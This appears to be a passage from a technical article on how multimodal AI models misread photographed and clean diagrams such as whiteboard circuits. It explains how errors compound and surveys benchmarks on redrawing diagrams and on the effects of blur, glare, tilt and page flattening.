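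For LLaVA, the probe detected no evidence in 15.6% of errors. If it detected none in 69.3% of the degraded pictures, the bound would be 1 − 15.6/69.3, or 77.5%, which matches the figure Veikherman and colleagues report. Their bound for Qwen is 61.0%. Both bounds depend on the assumption that the probe produces at least as many false alarms on degraded pictures as on pictures that truly lack the evidence.

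Increasing attention to the object corrected errors with detected evidence at twice the rate of errors without it, which supports the distinction. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly improved accuracy in four model families by masking the picture to highlight the regions that deep layers attended to. Neither result is specific to diagrams, and the connections in a circuit are much more complex than the color of a car.

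Models may struggle partly because some visual information is hard to put into words. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that models handle shapes with familiar names much better than shapes without them, although probes find enough information in the internal vectors for both. Teaching a model arbitrary names for the other shapes closed much of the gap. Unlike a resistor symbol, the path of a particular wire across a whiteboard has no name, which may partly explain why models such as GPT-4o identified components more reliably than connections.

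## From a photographed whiteboard to an answer, code or a drawing

In most experiments on the internals of open models, the model only had to give a short answer, such as a color or the name of a fruit. The whiteboard circuit requires a complete solution, and solving it shows how much each kind of mistake changes the result.

### Solving the circuit

The transcription is short: 12 V, R1 = 4 Ω, R2 = 6 Ω and R3 = 12 Ω. For the diagram structure, call the wire between the source and R1 point a, the junction after R1 point b, and the wire back to the source point 0. A list of the components, with the two points that each one connects, then describes the whole circuit:

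| Component | Connects | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Source | a and 0 | 12 V |
| R1 | a and b | 4 Ω |
| R2 | b and 0 | 6 Ω |
| R3 | b and 0 | 12 Ω |

Engineers call such a list a netlist, and circuit simulators accept it as input. It is a formal statement of the problem, so the calculation no longer needs the photo. R2 and R3 connect the same two points, which makes them parallel, and their combined resistance is

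1 / (1/6 + 1/12) = 4 Ω

Adding R1 gives a total of 8 Ω, so the source supplies 12/8 = 1.5 A. R1 and the parallel pair each drop 6 V, so 1 A flows through R2 and 0.5 A through R3.

A model may go from the picture to the equations without writing a list, but it needs the same information. The table shows how single mistakes change the current leaving the source.

| Mistake | Total resistance | Current |
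|---|---|---|
| None | 8 Ω | 1.5 A |
| Reading the 12 beside R3 as 72 | 9.54 Ω | 1.26 A |
| Reading the 12 beside the source as 72 | 8 Ω | 9 A |
| Reading the 6 beside R2 as 8 | 8.8 Ω | 1.36 A |
| Reading R3 as in series with R1 and R2 | 22 Ω | 0.55 A |
| Correct reading, but using 1/6 + 1/12 = 0.25 as the resistance of the pair | 4.25 Ω | 2.82 A |

Every row except the last has correct arithmetic and passes the usual checks. With R3 at 72 Ω, for example, the branch currents come to 1.16 A and 0.10 A, which add up to 1.26 A.

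The effect of a misreading also depends on the question. Reading R3 as 72 Ω lowers the total current by 16%, but it lowers the current through R3 from 0.5 A to about 0.1 A. If the model swaps the values of R2 and R3, the total current is still 1.5 A, so the mistake would show only if the question were about one of the branches.

### How errors compound

Suppose a model reads each label correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It reads the first label correctly with probability p, the first two with probability p × p, and all n with probability

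P(all correct) = pⁿ

If a model reads each label correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 96% chance of reading all four values in the circuit correctly. That chance falls to 82% for a diagram with twenty labels and 55% for one with sixty. To read all twenty labels correctly in 95% of diagrams, the model would need a per-label accuracy of about 99.7%. It also has to get the connections right, which adds to the number of possible errors.

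Real readings are not independent, because blur or glare can spoil many labels in one photo and none in the next. For the same average accuracy, this raises the chance of reading every label correctly. Suppose the model reads every label correctly in four photos out of five, and reads each label in the fifth with 95% accuracy. The average is still 99%, but the chance of getting all twenty right in a random photo is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95²⁰, or 87%. Labels also differ in difficulty, which lowers the chance. If the model always reads nineteen labels correctly and reads a smudged exponent correctly 80% of the time, the average is again 99%, but the chance of getting all twenty right is 80%.

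The formula also assumes that any misreading makes the result wrong. Some labels don't matter to the question, and a model may recheck a value that doesn't fit the rest of the diagram. On the other hand, one misreading can lead to others.

### Misreading and miscalculation

A user can often tell a reading error from a calculation error by redoing the calculation from the values and connections the model wrote down. If the result matches the model's wrong answer, the error is in the reading. For example, an answer of 1.26 A follows from R3 = 72 Ω, so the model misread the board. An answer of 2.82 A doesn't follow from a correct list of components, so the model miscalculated. This check only works if the model wrote down its readings and used them in its calculation.

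Many models can write a short program and run it. This avoids mistakes with fractions, signs and systems of equations, provided the program contains the right equations, but it doesn't correct a misread label. A program given 72 for R3 returns 1.2580645 A, which looks more trustworthy than 1.26 A but isn't. A misread connection causes an error message only if the resulting circuit is impossible, for instance because a component has a loose end. Misreading the circuit as three resistors in a single loop causes no error, because that circuit is valid. Models can also use code to crop, enlarge or measure the picture to try to read it more accurately.

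Some errors fall between the two kinds. In *CivilCADBench* (November 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave models a drawing of a bridge component and asked for a version with changed dimensions. One task lengthened a steel bar from 3,430 to 5,042 mm in an abutment cap, the concrete beam on top of a bridge's end support. GPT-6 Astra updated three of the bars correctly but made another 7,902 mm long instead of 8,712 mm and left one more unchanged, so all the totals were wrong.

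Zheng and colleagues call this a miscalculation. But GPT-6 Astra had also kept the cap rectangular, whereas the designer's cap was skewed. If the wrong length came from the wrong shape, the arithmetic may have been correct. The model could write and run code throughout the task but still made the error.

### Answering questions and rebuilding the diagram

A model can answer a question about a diagram after reading only part of it, but to redraw the diagram it has to get everything right. *Diagram-MMU* (Bo, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) compares the two tasks on 3,744 diagrams, including about 400 circuits. The diagrams come from manuals and websites for TikZ, a language for describing drawings in code. Models had to answer questions about each diagram, write TikZ code that reproduces it, and write code for an edited version.

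Gemini 3.0 Pro did best on the questions, answering 86.5% correctly, compared with 81.7% for GPT-5.2 and 68.8% for Claude 4.6 Opus. When rebuilding the drawings, the eleven general-purpose models scored between 31% and 57%, and Kimi K2.5 scored highest among them. This score is the average of four F1 values, which compare the elements of the new drawing with those of the original by type, text, color and position. An F1 value is high only if the new drawing contains most of the original's elements and few wrong ones.

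The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them exaggerates how much harder rebuilding is. Much of the gap comes from position, on which GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus scored only 8.0% and 9.2%, compared with between 62% and 71% on type, text and color. Without position, their averages would be about 66% and 67% instead of 51% and 52%. A redrawn circuit with a different layout can keep every connection and still lose points for position. None of the four scores directly measures whether a wire joins the right two components, so a circuit with a wrong connection could also score well.

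Bo and colleagues then let six models work as agents on 300 of the diagrams, in several steps and with extra material. In one setting, similar to the procedure for the whiteboard circuit, the model had to write the diagram as code before answering. The table shows the models' accuracy on 600 questions when they answered directly, and the change in percentage points under the other settings.

| Model | Direct answer | With a list of the diagram's elements | Must write code first | May write code first | May write code and search a TikZ manual |
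|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | +0.5 | −3.2 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 88.3% | +1.2 | −2.5 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.7% | −7.3 | −1.3 | −4.3 | −5.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 86.0% | +1.0 | +0.8 | −1.8 | −8.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.7% | 0.0 | +3.8 | −2.0 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.7% | +3.0 | −1.3 | −2.3 | −3.3 |

Writing the code first lowered the scores of four models, perhaps because errors in the code led to wrong answers. A netlist is much shorter than TikZ code and doesn't record the layout, so it might work better, but this study doesn't test that. Asking a model to list its readings still helps the user check the answer, even if it doesn't make the model more accurate.

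Bo and colleagues conclude that Claude 4.6 Opus improved on all three tasks when used as an agent. On questions, its average gain was 0.4 points, or about two answers out of 600, and its score fell in two of the four settings. The evidence of improvement is stronger for rebuilding, where Claude's F1 score rose by 5.1 points when it had a list of elements and access to the manual. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 5.0 points in the same setting. With the manual alone, Gemini kept searching until it reached its length limit.

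### Redrawing printed figures

Tran, He and colleagues (November 2026), in *HistGramBench*, checked relations instead of positions. They had models redraw 2,507 mathematical figures, printed between 1551 and 1933, as TikZ code. There was no original code for comparison, so GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K2.5 listed facts about each figure, such as which point lies on which circle, and the researchers kept those that both models supported, about 46 per figure. Software then tested most of these facts on the new drawing. For example, two lines count as parallel if their directions differ by at most 1.5 degrees and they don't lie on top of each other.

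The six models were inexpensive, since a library would need cheap models to process whole collections. They recovered between 20% and 59% of the facts, and Gemma 4 26B recovered the most. The low scores came mainly from answers that produced no drawing, rather than from misreading. Between 27% and 49% of answers failed this way, accounting for 58% to 85% of the score each model lost. Claude Haiku 4.5's code failed to compile for 1,218 figures, in 1,009 cases because it left out the commands that mark where the document begins and ends. When its code worked, the model recovered 73% of the facts.

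Running code does help with errors like this one, because the software reports them immediately. Tran and colleagues gave models one attempt and didn't repair their code. A model that could test its code and try again would probably score much higher.

The working drawings contained errors that no compiler would report. Putting the right label on the wrong object was the most common label error, accounting for 46% to 60% of them, depending on the model. On the whiteboard, an example would be writing the 6 beside R3. Among drawings that included at least 80% of a figure's elements, 21% to 36% contradicted at least one relation in the original. Adding text from the same page made almost no difference on average.

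No human checked the lists of facts for these figures. In an earlier check on synthetic diagrams, with a different pair of models, 170 of 172 listed facts were true, but the lists covered only about half of all true facts. Facts that two models agree on are probably easier to see than the rest, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

### Engineering drawings

Zheng and colleagues report much better results with newer models. Their test uses construction drawings of bridges and tunnels, with a median of 523 lines, labels and other elements per page. For the single-page questions, a model has to match printed values to the right objects. Each question has six options, one to four of which are correct, and the model must choose all the correct options and no others. Random guessing would succeed once in 56 attempts.

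To redraw a diagram, the models wrote code that produced an editable file, and they could preview the result before submitting it. The table shows results for five of the seven models.

| Model | Questions about one page | Redrawing a page | Lines on the right layer | Changed values in a new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 91.2 | 59.9 | 47.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.5% | 90.4 | 58.9 | 49.1% |
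| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2% | 59.8 | 40.8 | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 60.4% | 81.3 | 63.2 | 37.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 57.4% | 76.1 | 70.8 | 19.2% |

GPT-6 Astra redrew pages with nearly all lines, text and dimensions in the right places. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse, although in August it was the best model on the textbook circuits of *CircuitReason-1k*. Current models may therefore be better at rebuilding diagrams than the early-2026 models that scored low in *Diagram-MMU*.

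Layers are groups within the file, such as all reinforcement bars, that an engineer can select and edit together. They aren't visible on the printed page, so a model has to infer them from what each line depicts. If it infers them wrongly, the drawing can look perfect but be awkward to edit.

Designing a new page from an old one was the hardest task. The two GPT-6 models removed just over 80% of the values that needed removing but wrote only about half of the new ones correctly. They evidently recognized what a change affected more often than they worked out the new values. Submitting the old drawing unchanged would have earned an overall page score 6.0 and 8.9 points higher than theirs. There were only 19 design tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

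Models that read pages well didn't always redraw them well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash answered fewer questions than GPT-5.6 Sol but redrew pages much better. DeepSeek's interface converts an image into only about 1,024 visual tokens, so the researchers sent each page with four enlarged sections. GPT-6 Astra did worst on questions about which items a count includes, scoring 87.0%, compared with 95.7% for looking up values in tables.

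### Code from a flowchart

A whiteboard may also show the plan of a program. *Exploring the Potential of Program Flowcharts on Code Generation Using Multimodal LLMs* (Toi, Xiao and colleagues, July 2026) tested GPT-4o on 132 beginner programming problems, with and without a flowchart. The share of its programs that passed all tests rose from 74.9% without a flowchart to 85.1% with one. These figures give the four difficulty levels equal weight, although the easiest has only ten problems. Weighting all problems equally lowers both figures by about three points and leaves the gain at about ten points.

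The researchers generated the flowcharts from correct solutions, so each flowchart showed GPT-4o how to solve the problem. A person's sketch of a half-finished idea would help less. Even with a flowchart of the solution, GPT-4o failed on 44.5% of the hardest problems. When the flowchart showed only the outermost steps of the program, accuracy was 71.9%, three percentage points lower than without a flowchart. The detail inside loops and branches seems to have provided most of the benefit.

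Toi and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so the scores describe an older model. The comparison between detailed and sketchy flowcharts may still hold for newer models, but that would need testing.

### Grading hand-drawn diagrams

*SketchJudge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models can grade a drawing. Eighteen people drew 1,015 answers to 300 questions about geometry, physics, charts and flowcharts. Each model received the question, a clean reference diagram and one hand-drawn answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. Comparing the two pictures wasn't enough, because a correct answer may have a different layout and a wrong one may differ from the reference in a single label.

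GPT-5 graded 78.4% of the answers correctly, the best result among 16 models, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 77.7%. A model that rejected every answer would have scored 54%, the share that were wrong, and the smallest models did no better. GPT-5 scored 82.6% on charts but 73.4% on physics. Some models rejected correct drawings too often, while others accepted wrong ones that looked plausible.

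Three people without special training scored 83.3%, but they graded only 160 of the answers, so the five-point gap between them and GPT-5 could be partly due to chance. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Su and colleagues give no results for the current generation.

### Photographs and clean files

None of these tests used phone photos of a whiteboard. Bo and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, and Toi and colleagues used clean images that software had produced from files. Tran and colleagues used scanned pages and library images of printed figures. *SketchJudge* comes closest. Su and colleagues digitized drawings made on paper or a screen and kept the uneven strokes, construction lines and slight tilt.

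Epoch AI, a research group, uses photographs to test whether models can find the mistake in wrongly assembled IKEA furniture. The best model in November 2025 succeeded 28% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 80% in September 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). A machine-generated news item, DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率*, reports 60 photos and a median time of about three minutes. If there were 60 photos, the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, far too small to explain the rise.

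The furniture test is somewhat like reading a diagram, since the model has to compare the photo with the assembly instructions and find a misplaced part. But a shelf in the wrong slot is much larger in the picture than a minus sign or the dot that joins two wires.

In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, agents draw an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photos of its interior, for 50 apartments in turn. The score measures how well the connections between rooms match the real ones, with 0 for random plans and 1 for perfect ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human baseline. The model has to work out connections from photographs, as it does with a circuit, but between rooms rather than between thin lines on a board.

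## How blur, tilt, glare and handwriting change the result

Room lighting, camera angle and hand movement can cause defects in a phone photo of the whiteboard circuit. These defects change the image patches before the model turns them into visual tokens. Some only make marks fainter or smaller, while others hide them completely.

### What each defect does to the pixels

An unfocused lens or a moving phone spreads the light from one point on the board over several pixels, so each pixel becomes an average of its surroundings. If the average covers w pixels across a narrower line, s pixels wide, the line keeps s/w of its contrast with the board. Under a 9-pixel blur, a minus sign with a 3-pixel stroke keeps a third of its contrast and spreads over 11 rows of pixels. Movement blurs mostly in one direction. If the phone moves sideways, the vertical bar of a plus sign fades and the horizontal bar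 stays almost intact, so the plus can look like a minus.

Resizing averages neighboring pixels, as blur does, so it removes some of the same detail. When a system shrinks each side of the photo to 36%, a 9-pixel blur becomes about 3 pixels wide, and resizing would have removed much of the detail lost to the blur anyway. A sharp photo therefore helps most when the token budget is large, because the system shrinks the photo less.

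Shadow and glare differ in how much they destroy. Leaving aside the camera's own processing, the value of a pixel is roughly

pixel = min(255, light × reflectance + reflection)

Suppose the board reflects 90% of the light and the ink 30%. Under 250 units of light, the camera records the board as 225 and the ink as 75. In a shadow with a fifth of the light, it records 45 and 15. The difference has shrunk from 150 to 30, but the ratio is still three to one, so software can brighten the area, although this also amplifies the camera's noise. Glare is the reflection of a lamp or window in the glossy surface. If it adds 200 units to the well-lit board, the board and the ink would reach 425 and 275, but the camera records both as 255, its maximum value, and the file contains no trace of the ink in that patch.

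Perspective makes distant parts of the board smaller. A point (x, y) on a flat board appears in the photo at

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + 1)

y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + 1)

where the position of the camera determines the eight numbers a to h. The shared denominator grows with distance from the camera. If the right edge of the board is twice as far away as the left edge, a digit that is 40 pixels high on the left is 20 pixels high on the right, and 7 pixels after shrinking to 36%. It is narrower still, because the camera views the board at a slant.

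Rotating a photo changes the shapes and order of its characters but not their size. An upside-down 6, for example, looks like a 9. In a photo turned by 90°, a line of text runs down the grid of patches, so neighbouring letters end up far apart in the sequence of visual tokens.

A single set of eight numbers can correct the perspective in a photo of a flat page but not a curved one, because each part of a curved page shifts by a different amount. A line of text near the spine of a notebook can rise to the height of the line above it. Whiteboards don't have this problem because they are rigid.

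Moiré appears in photos of screens because the camera samples one grid of pixels with another. If the screen's pixels repeat every 1.05 camera pixels, the grids move out of alignment and back every 1/(1 − 1/1.05) = 21 camera pixels. This produces bands, often colored, that are unrelated to the content and run across thin lines.

Handwriting over print usually hides little of the print but adds many marks. The patch that covers a printed 6 may also contain a pen stroke, and the model has to distinguish the question from someone's attempt to answer it. On a whiteboard, half-erased marks from an earlier problem can cause the same difficulty.

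### Photographed pages of text

The most careful measurements of these defects use pages of text. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made five new versions of each of 1,355 pages with known content. These were a scan of the printed page, a photo of it bent or crumpled, a photo of it under poor light, a photo of it from a tilted camera, and a photo of the digital page on a screen. Because all five versions have the same content, differences between the columns below come from the defects. The score, out of 100, averages the accuracy of text, tables and formulas.

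| Model | Scan | Bent paper | Screen | Poor light | Tilted camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.5 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 89.4 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 92.1 | 86.0 | 82.5 | 89.6 | 77.5 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.7 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.3 | 92.7 |

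Gemini 3 Pro's score barely changed with any of the defects, while GPT-5.2 lost more than nine points when the camera was tilted. The two PaddleOCR models are small, with 0.9 billion parameters each, and specialize in reading documents. Baidu made both models and the test. The loss from a tilted camera fell from 14.6 points in the older version to 2.1 in the newer one, so training can remove most of this weakness even in a small model. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later specialist model that averages 95.2 over the five conditions, two points more than PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, with its largest gain on bent pages.

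The test leaves out the worst photos. Cui and colleagues retook any that were too blurred to read and turned every photo upright. A user in a hurry may not retake or rotate a photo.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept more of this variety in *MDPBench*. They photographed each of 850 pages, in 17 languages, twice indoors and once outdoors, with bent paper, glare, shadows and distracting backgrounds. Some photos were upside down.

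| Model | Digital page | Photographed page | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4 | 85.1 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 69.3 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.6 | 63.0 | 22.6 |

The last three models score within a point of one another on digital pages but 12 points apart on photographed ones, so a model's score on clean files doesn't reliably predict how well it will handle a photo. GPT-5.2 did worse on these photos than under any single defect in Cui and colleagues' test. Possible reasons include the upside-down photos, the wider range of languages, and the combination of several defects in one picture.

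Li and colleagues also cropped out formulas and tables and tested them separately. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 93.4 to 90.5 on formulas and from 75.9 to 69.2 on tables. A table depends on which cell belongs to which row and column, so the larger drop on tables may mean that photographs damage structure more than symbols. But the two scores measure different things, and a table is much more regular than a circuit.

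### How flattening the page recovers accuracy

To flatten a photographed page, software finds the point in the photo that matches each pixel of the flat copy and uses the color at that point. For a whiteboard, it needs only the eight numbers in the perspective formulas. Each corner of the board supplies two equations, one for each coordinate, so the four corners determine all eight numbers. Curved paper requires a grid of control points that records how far each part of the page has shifted.

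*DocPTBench* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of flattening by comparing model errors on 981 digital pages, 1,381 photographed versions, and the same photographs after a commercial service had flattened them. The error is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a model's output into the correct one, divided by the length of the longer of the two. The table gives this error in percent for English pages, averaged over text, formulas, tables and reading order.

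| Model | Digital page | Photographed | Flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.8 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 16.6 | 27.7 | 19.0 |
| Doubao-1.6-vision | 22.5 | 54.7 | 30.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 10.5 | 37.5 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 13.4 | 54.4 | 22.1 |

Flattening recovered 77% to 80% of the loss for every model here except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had lost little and regained about a third of it. The remaining errors probably come from blur and uneven light, which flattening doesn't correct.

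Two details of the test make it less certain how much correcting the geometry helps on its own. Only 400 of the photographed versions are real photos, showing 100 pages under four conditions each, and software simulated the other 981. The flattening service also appears to crop and enhance the picture, so some of the improvement may come from removing the background or sharpening the text.

Flattening helps many document-reading systems because they work in two stages. The first stage draws rectangles around paragraphs, tables and formulas, and the second reads the contents of each rectangle. A curved line of text can extend outside its rectangle, so the second stage receives only part of the line, perhaps with a piece of the line above, and can't recover the rest. Du and colleagues found that the average error rose by 25 points for specialized document models and by 18 for general multimodal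 models, and they attribute the difference to the rectangles.

A comparison in Li and colleagues' results supports this explanation. PaddleOCR-VL and its successor, version 1.5, score almost the same on digital pages (87.6 and 87.4), but on photographed pages the original scores 63.6 and version 1.5 scores 75.2. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to regions no longer having to be rectangles. Similarly, *RT-DocLayout* (2026) reports that systems with rectangular boxes lost more accuracy on warped and skewed pages than its own system, which uses more precise outlines.

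A system can also learn the geometry instead of flattening the page beforehand. Cai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *TeleOCR*, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about two million artificially distorted pages, so that it learned to predict control points and to outline each region with a polygon. Because a straight edge needs few points and a crease needs many, they choose the points by a score:

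S = d(1 + λκ)

Here d is the distance from a point on the true outline to the simplified outline, κ is how sharply the true outline bends at that point, and λ sets how much the bending counts. A sharp fold may stay close to the simplified outline, so d alone could fail to reveal it.

*Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) introduced Wild-OmniDocBench, a set of photographs of document pages. People took them either of printed pages that they had folded, bent or crumpled, or of pages on a screen. TeleOCR scored 88.5 on this benchmark, slightly ahead of Xiaomi-OCR-0 (87.9) and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 (87.4). It scored 96.9 on a newer and larger set of digital pages. The sets aren't identical, but the gap of about eight points suggests that photographs are still a problem for the best specialized document models.

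General models may have caught up with TeleOCR on photographed and scanned pages. On another benchmark that Cai and colleagues used, TeleOCR led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 86.9 to 70.0 on clean pages. On real photographs and scans of the same material, TeleOCR fell to 70.9 and Gemini rose slightly to 72.0.

Flattening a photographed diagram restores right angles, parallel lines and consistent sizes, which could help a model match labels to symbols. It adds no detail, so a digit that occupied 20 pixels on the far side of the whiteboard is just as coarse when stretched to 40. None of these studies measured whether flattening helps a model follow wires.

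### Photographed school questions with figures

*MATHREAL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the whiteboard problem, because its photos contain figures and the model has to solve mathematics questions. The researchers selected 2,000 photos from 1.5 million user-uploaded photos of such questions. Each has one complete question in Chinese and a figure that matters to the solution. Three multimodal models had to approve every photo before people checked it, which may have removed some of the least readable ones.

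Annotators labelled each photo for 14 kinds of defect, most of them on a scale from 0 to 3. Four concern image quality: blur, bad exposure, shadow and glare. Four concern geometry: rotation, tilt within the picture, a slanted camera and bent paper. The other six are handwritten question text, print showing through from the back, marks on the question, marks on the figure, handwritten answers and handwritten working.

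Feng and colleagues tested 40 multimodal models on a subset of 480 questions, many of which have several parts. Their strict score counts a question only if every part is right, while their loose score gives credit for each correct part. Three right answers out of four earn 0 on the strict score and 0.75 on the loose one. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro had the highest loose score, 53.9%, and a strict score of 41.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 51.1% loose and 40.8% strict, and GPT-4o scored 23.0% and 13.5%.

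GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model, graded the answers. It was instructed to give full marks to any proof or drawing question without checking the answer, and to accept a correct number with a missing unit, so the scores are approximate, and generous on some questions. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models.

The study's six settings help to separate reading from reasoning. In the basic setting, the model received only the photo. In another, it had to transcribe the question, describe the figure and solve the problem in one response. Two settings gave the model the photo and its own earlier transcription, and one of these also included its own description of the figure. The last two replaced the model's text with correct versions written by people. The table shows loose scores for four of the settings and a separate score for how well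 each model transcribed the question.

| Model | Transcription score | Photo only | With own transcription | With correct question text | With correct text and figure description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro | 89.8 | 53.9 | 52.6 | 61.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0 | 51.1 | 59.3 | 62.0 | 66.0 |
| o3 | 78.4 | 35.4 | 33.0 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 23.0 | 22.7 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
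| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 36.5 | 45.1 |
| Grok-4 | 35.6 | 5.4 | 9.7 | 45.8 | 57.7 |

Grok-4 scored only 5.4% from the photo but did better than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 once it had the correct text and a description of the figure. Its main problem was reading the printed question, since the correct text alone raised its score to 45.8%. For o3, the correct text added 12.4 points and the description of the figure another 10.7, so the figure was almost as large an obstacle as the text. GPT-4o reached only 38.7% even with both.

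Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 8.2 points from its own transcription, which contained only what was already in the photo. Adding its own description of the figure brought it to 61.9%, about the same as with the correct text. Apparently it could read most of the photos but used them better in two steps. The method isn't reliable in general, since o4-mini fell from 35.0% to 30.9% with its own transcription and description, and to 24.4% when it had to do everything in one response.

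Even when given a correct written description of the figure, the best models lost about a third of the marks. Some of these losses must be reasoning errors, although a description can also omit something the figure shows. DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, scored 53.8% from the text and description alone, almost the same as the best multimodal model scored with the photo.

### Clean copies of the same questions

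Feng and colleagues also found clean versions of 175 of the questions on the web and gave both versions to 24 models. The models scored about 6 points higher on the clean versions on average, and the largest gain was 13.3 points, for Llama 4 Maverick.

| Model | Photo | Clean image | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.5 | 31.8 | +13.3 |
| o3 | 40.7 | 53.1 | +12.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 20.1 | 31.8 | +11.7 |
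| GPT-4o | 24.1 | 31.0 | +6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 56.3 | 0.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro | 62.9 | 59.9 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.5 | 51.1 | −3.4 |

A change of three points is about five questions, so the two negative results could be chance. Another possible explanation is that many of the photos include handwriting, and a pupil's working can give away part of the solution. Feng and colleagues found that handwritten answers and marks on the figure slightly helped Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro but slightly hurt Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model InternVL3-78B. A model that relies on a pupil's working would presumably do worse when that working is wrong.

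Rotation had a larger effect, lowering strict accuracy by about 25 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 20 for Doubao-seed-1.6, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were largely unaffected. These figures are less precise than Cui and colleagues' comparison of defects, because only some of the 175 photos were rotated and those may have had other defects too. Still, turning a photo upright before sending it is easy, and the two models' losses suggest that it can greatly improve accuracy.

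Feng and colleagues examined 100 questions that Doubao-1.5-thinking-vision-pro had failed completely and 100 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed completely. Misread text and figures together accounted for 40% to 50% of the failures, and reasoning errors for over a third. The rest were calculation errors, invented facts and refusals to answer.

Giving the models correct text and descriptions recovered 22% of the marks that Doubao had lost when working from the photo alone and 30% of those that Gemini had lost, which suggests a smaller role for reading. This is compatible with the larger estimate, because a model whose first mistake is misreading a hard question may still get it wrong when given the correct reading.

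### Defects in diagrams

MATHREAL mixes printed text with figures, and its photos have several defects at once. *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) is a more controlled test of diagrams alone. It uses computer-generated drawings, including networks of numbered circles joined by straight lines. A transcription counts as exact only if the model gets the whole structure right.

Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of 170 clean drawings exactly. The count was 165 and 167 for two blurred versions, 163 with a perspective distortion of 12%, and 160 for a version made to resemble a photo. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the count most, to 153. That drop is probably too large to be chance, though the smaller ones could be. JPEG stores fine detail only roughly within each block of 8 × 8 pixels, which leaves faint ripples beside sharp lines. Messaging apps often compress photos heavily, so it is safer to send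 the original file.

These results are much better than one would expect from the text-page scores of early 2026, but the task was also easier. The defects were apparently simulated, and the drawings have clean, straight lines and a simple, regular style. The circles' numbers are far easier to predict than resistor values. Circuits also have several kinds of symbol, and their labels are often much smaller than their components.

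None of the tests described here includes photographs of real whiteboards. MATHREAL comes closest in using real phone photos of problems with figures, but most of its questions are printed on paper. The grading test by Su and colleagues comes closest for hand-drawn lines. Of its 1,015 diagrams, 771 are freehand drawings and the rest were made with a stylus or other digital tools. Its scores combine reading the drawing with judging whether it is correct. Neither test measures how often glare on a glossy board makes a model miss a wire or a value.

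## What models misread in clean diagrams

Computer-drawn figures have no glare, blur or smudged ink, yet models misread them too. A better photo can't prevent these errors.

In 2024, *Vision language models are blind* tested four models on seven tasks that a five-year-old could do. The models averaged 58%. The table shows the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four. It splits the task of counting overlapping shapes into two parts.

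| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting how often two lines cross (0, 1 or 2 times) | 33% | 42% | 75% |
| Telling whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| Naming the circled letter in a word | 6% | 74% | 88% |
| Counting overlapping circles | 20% | 41% | 66% |
| Counting overlapping pentagons | 20% | 20% | 78% |
| Counting nested squares | 25% | 56% | 92% |
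| Counting the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 40% | 74% |
| Counting the paths between two stations on a simple map | 33% | 53% | 58% |

Most models did better when the shapes were further apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles rose from 66% to 100% when the circles didn't overlap. These models are now obsolete. The 2026 tests below use similar but not identical drawings, so comparing the scores gives only a rough idea of how much has changed.

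### Counting

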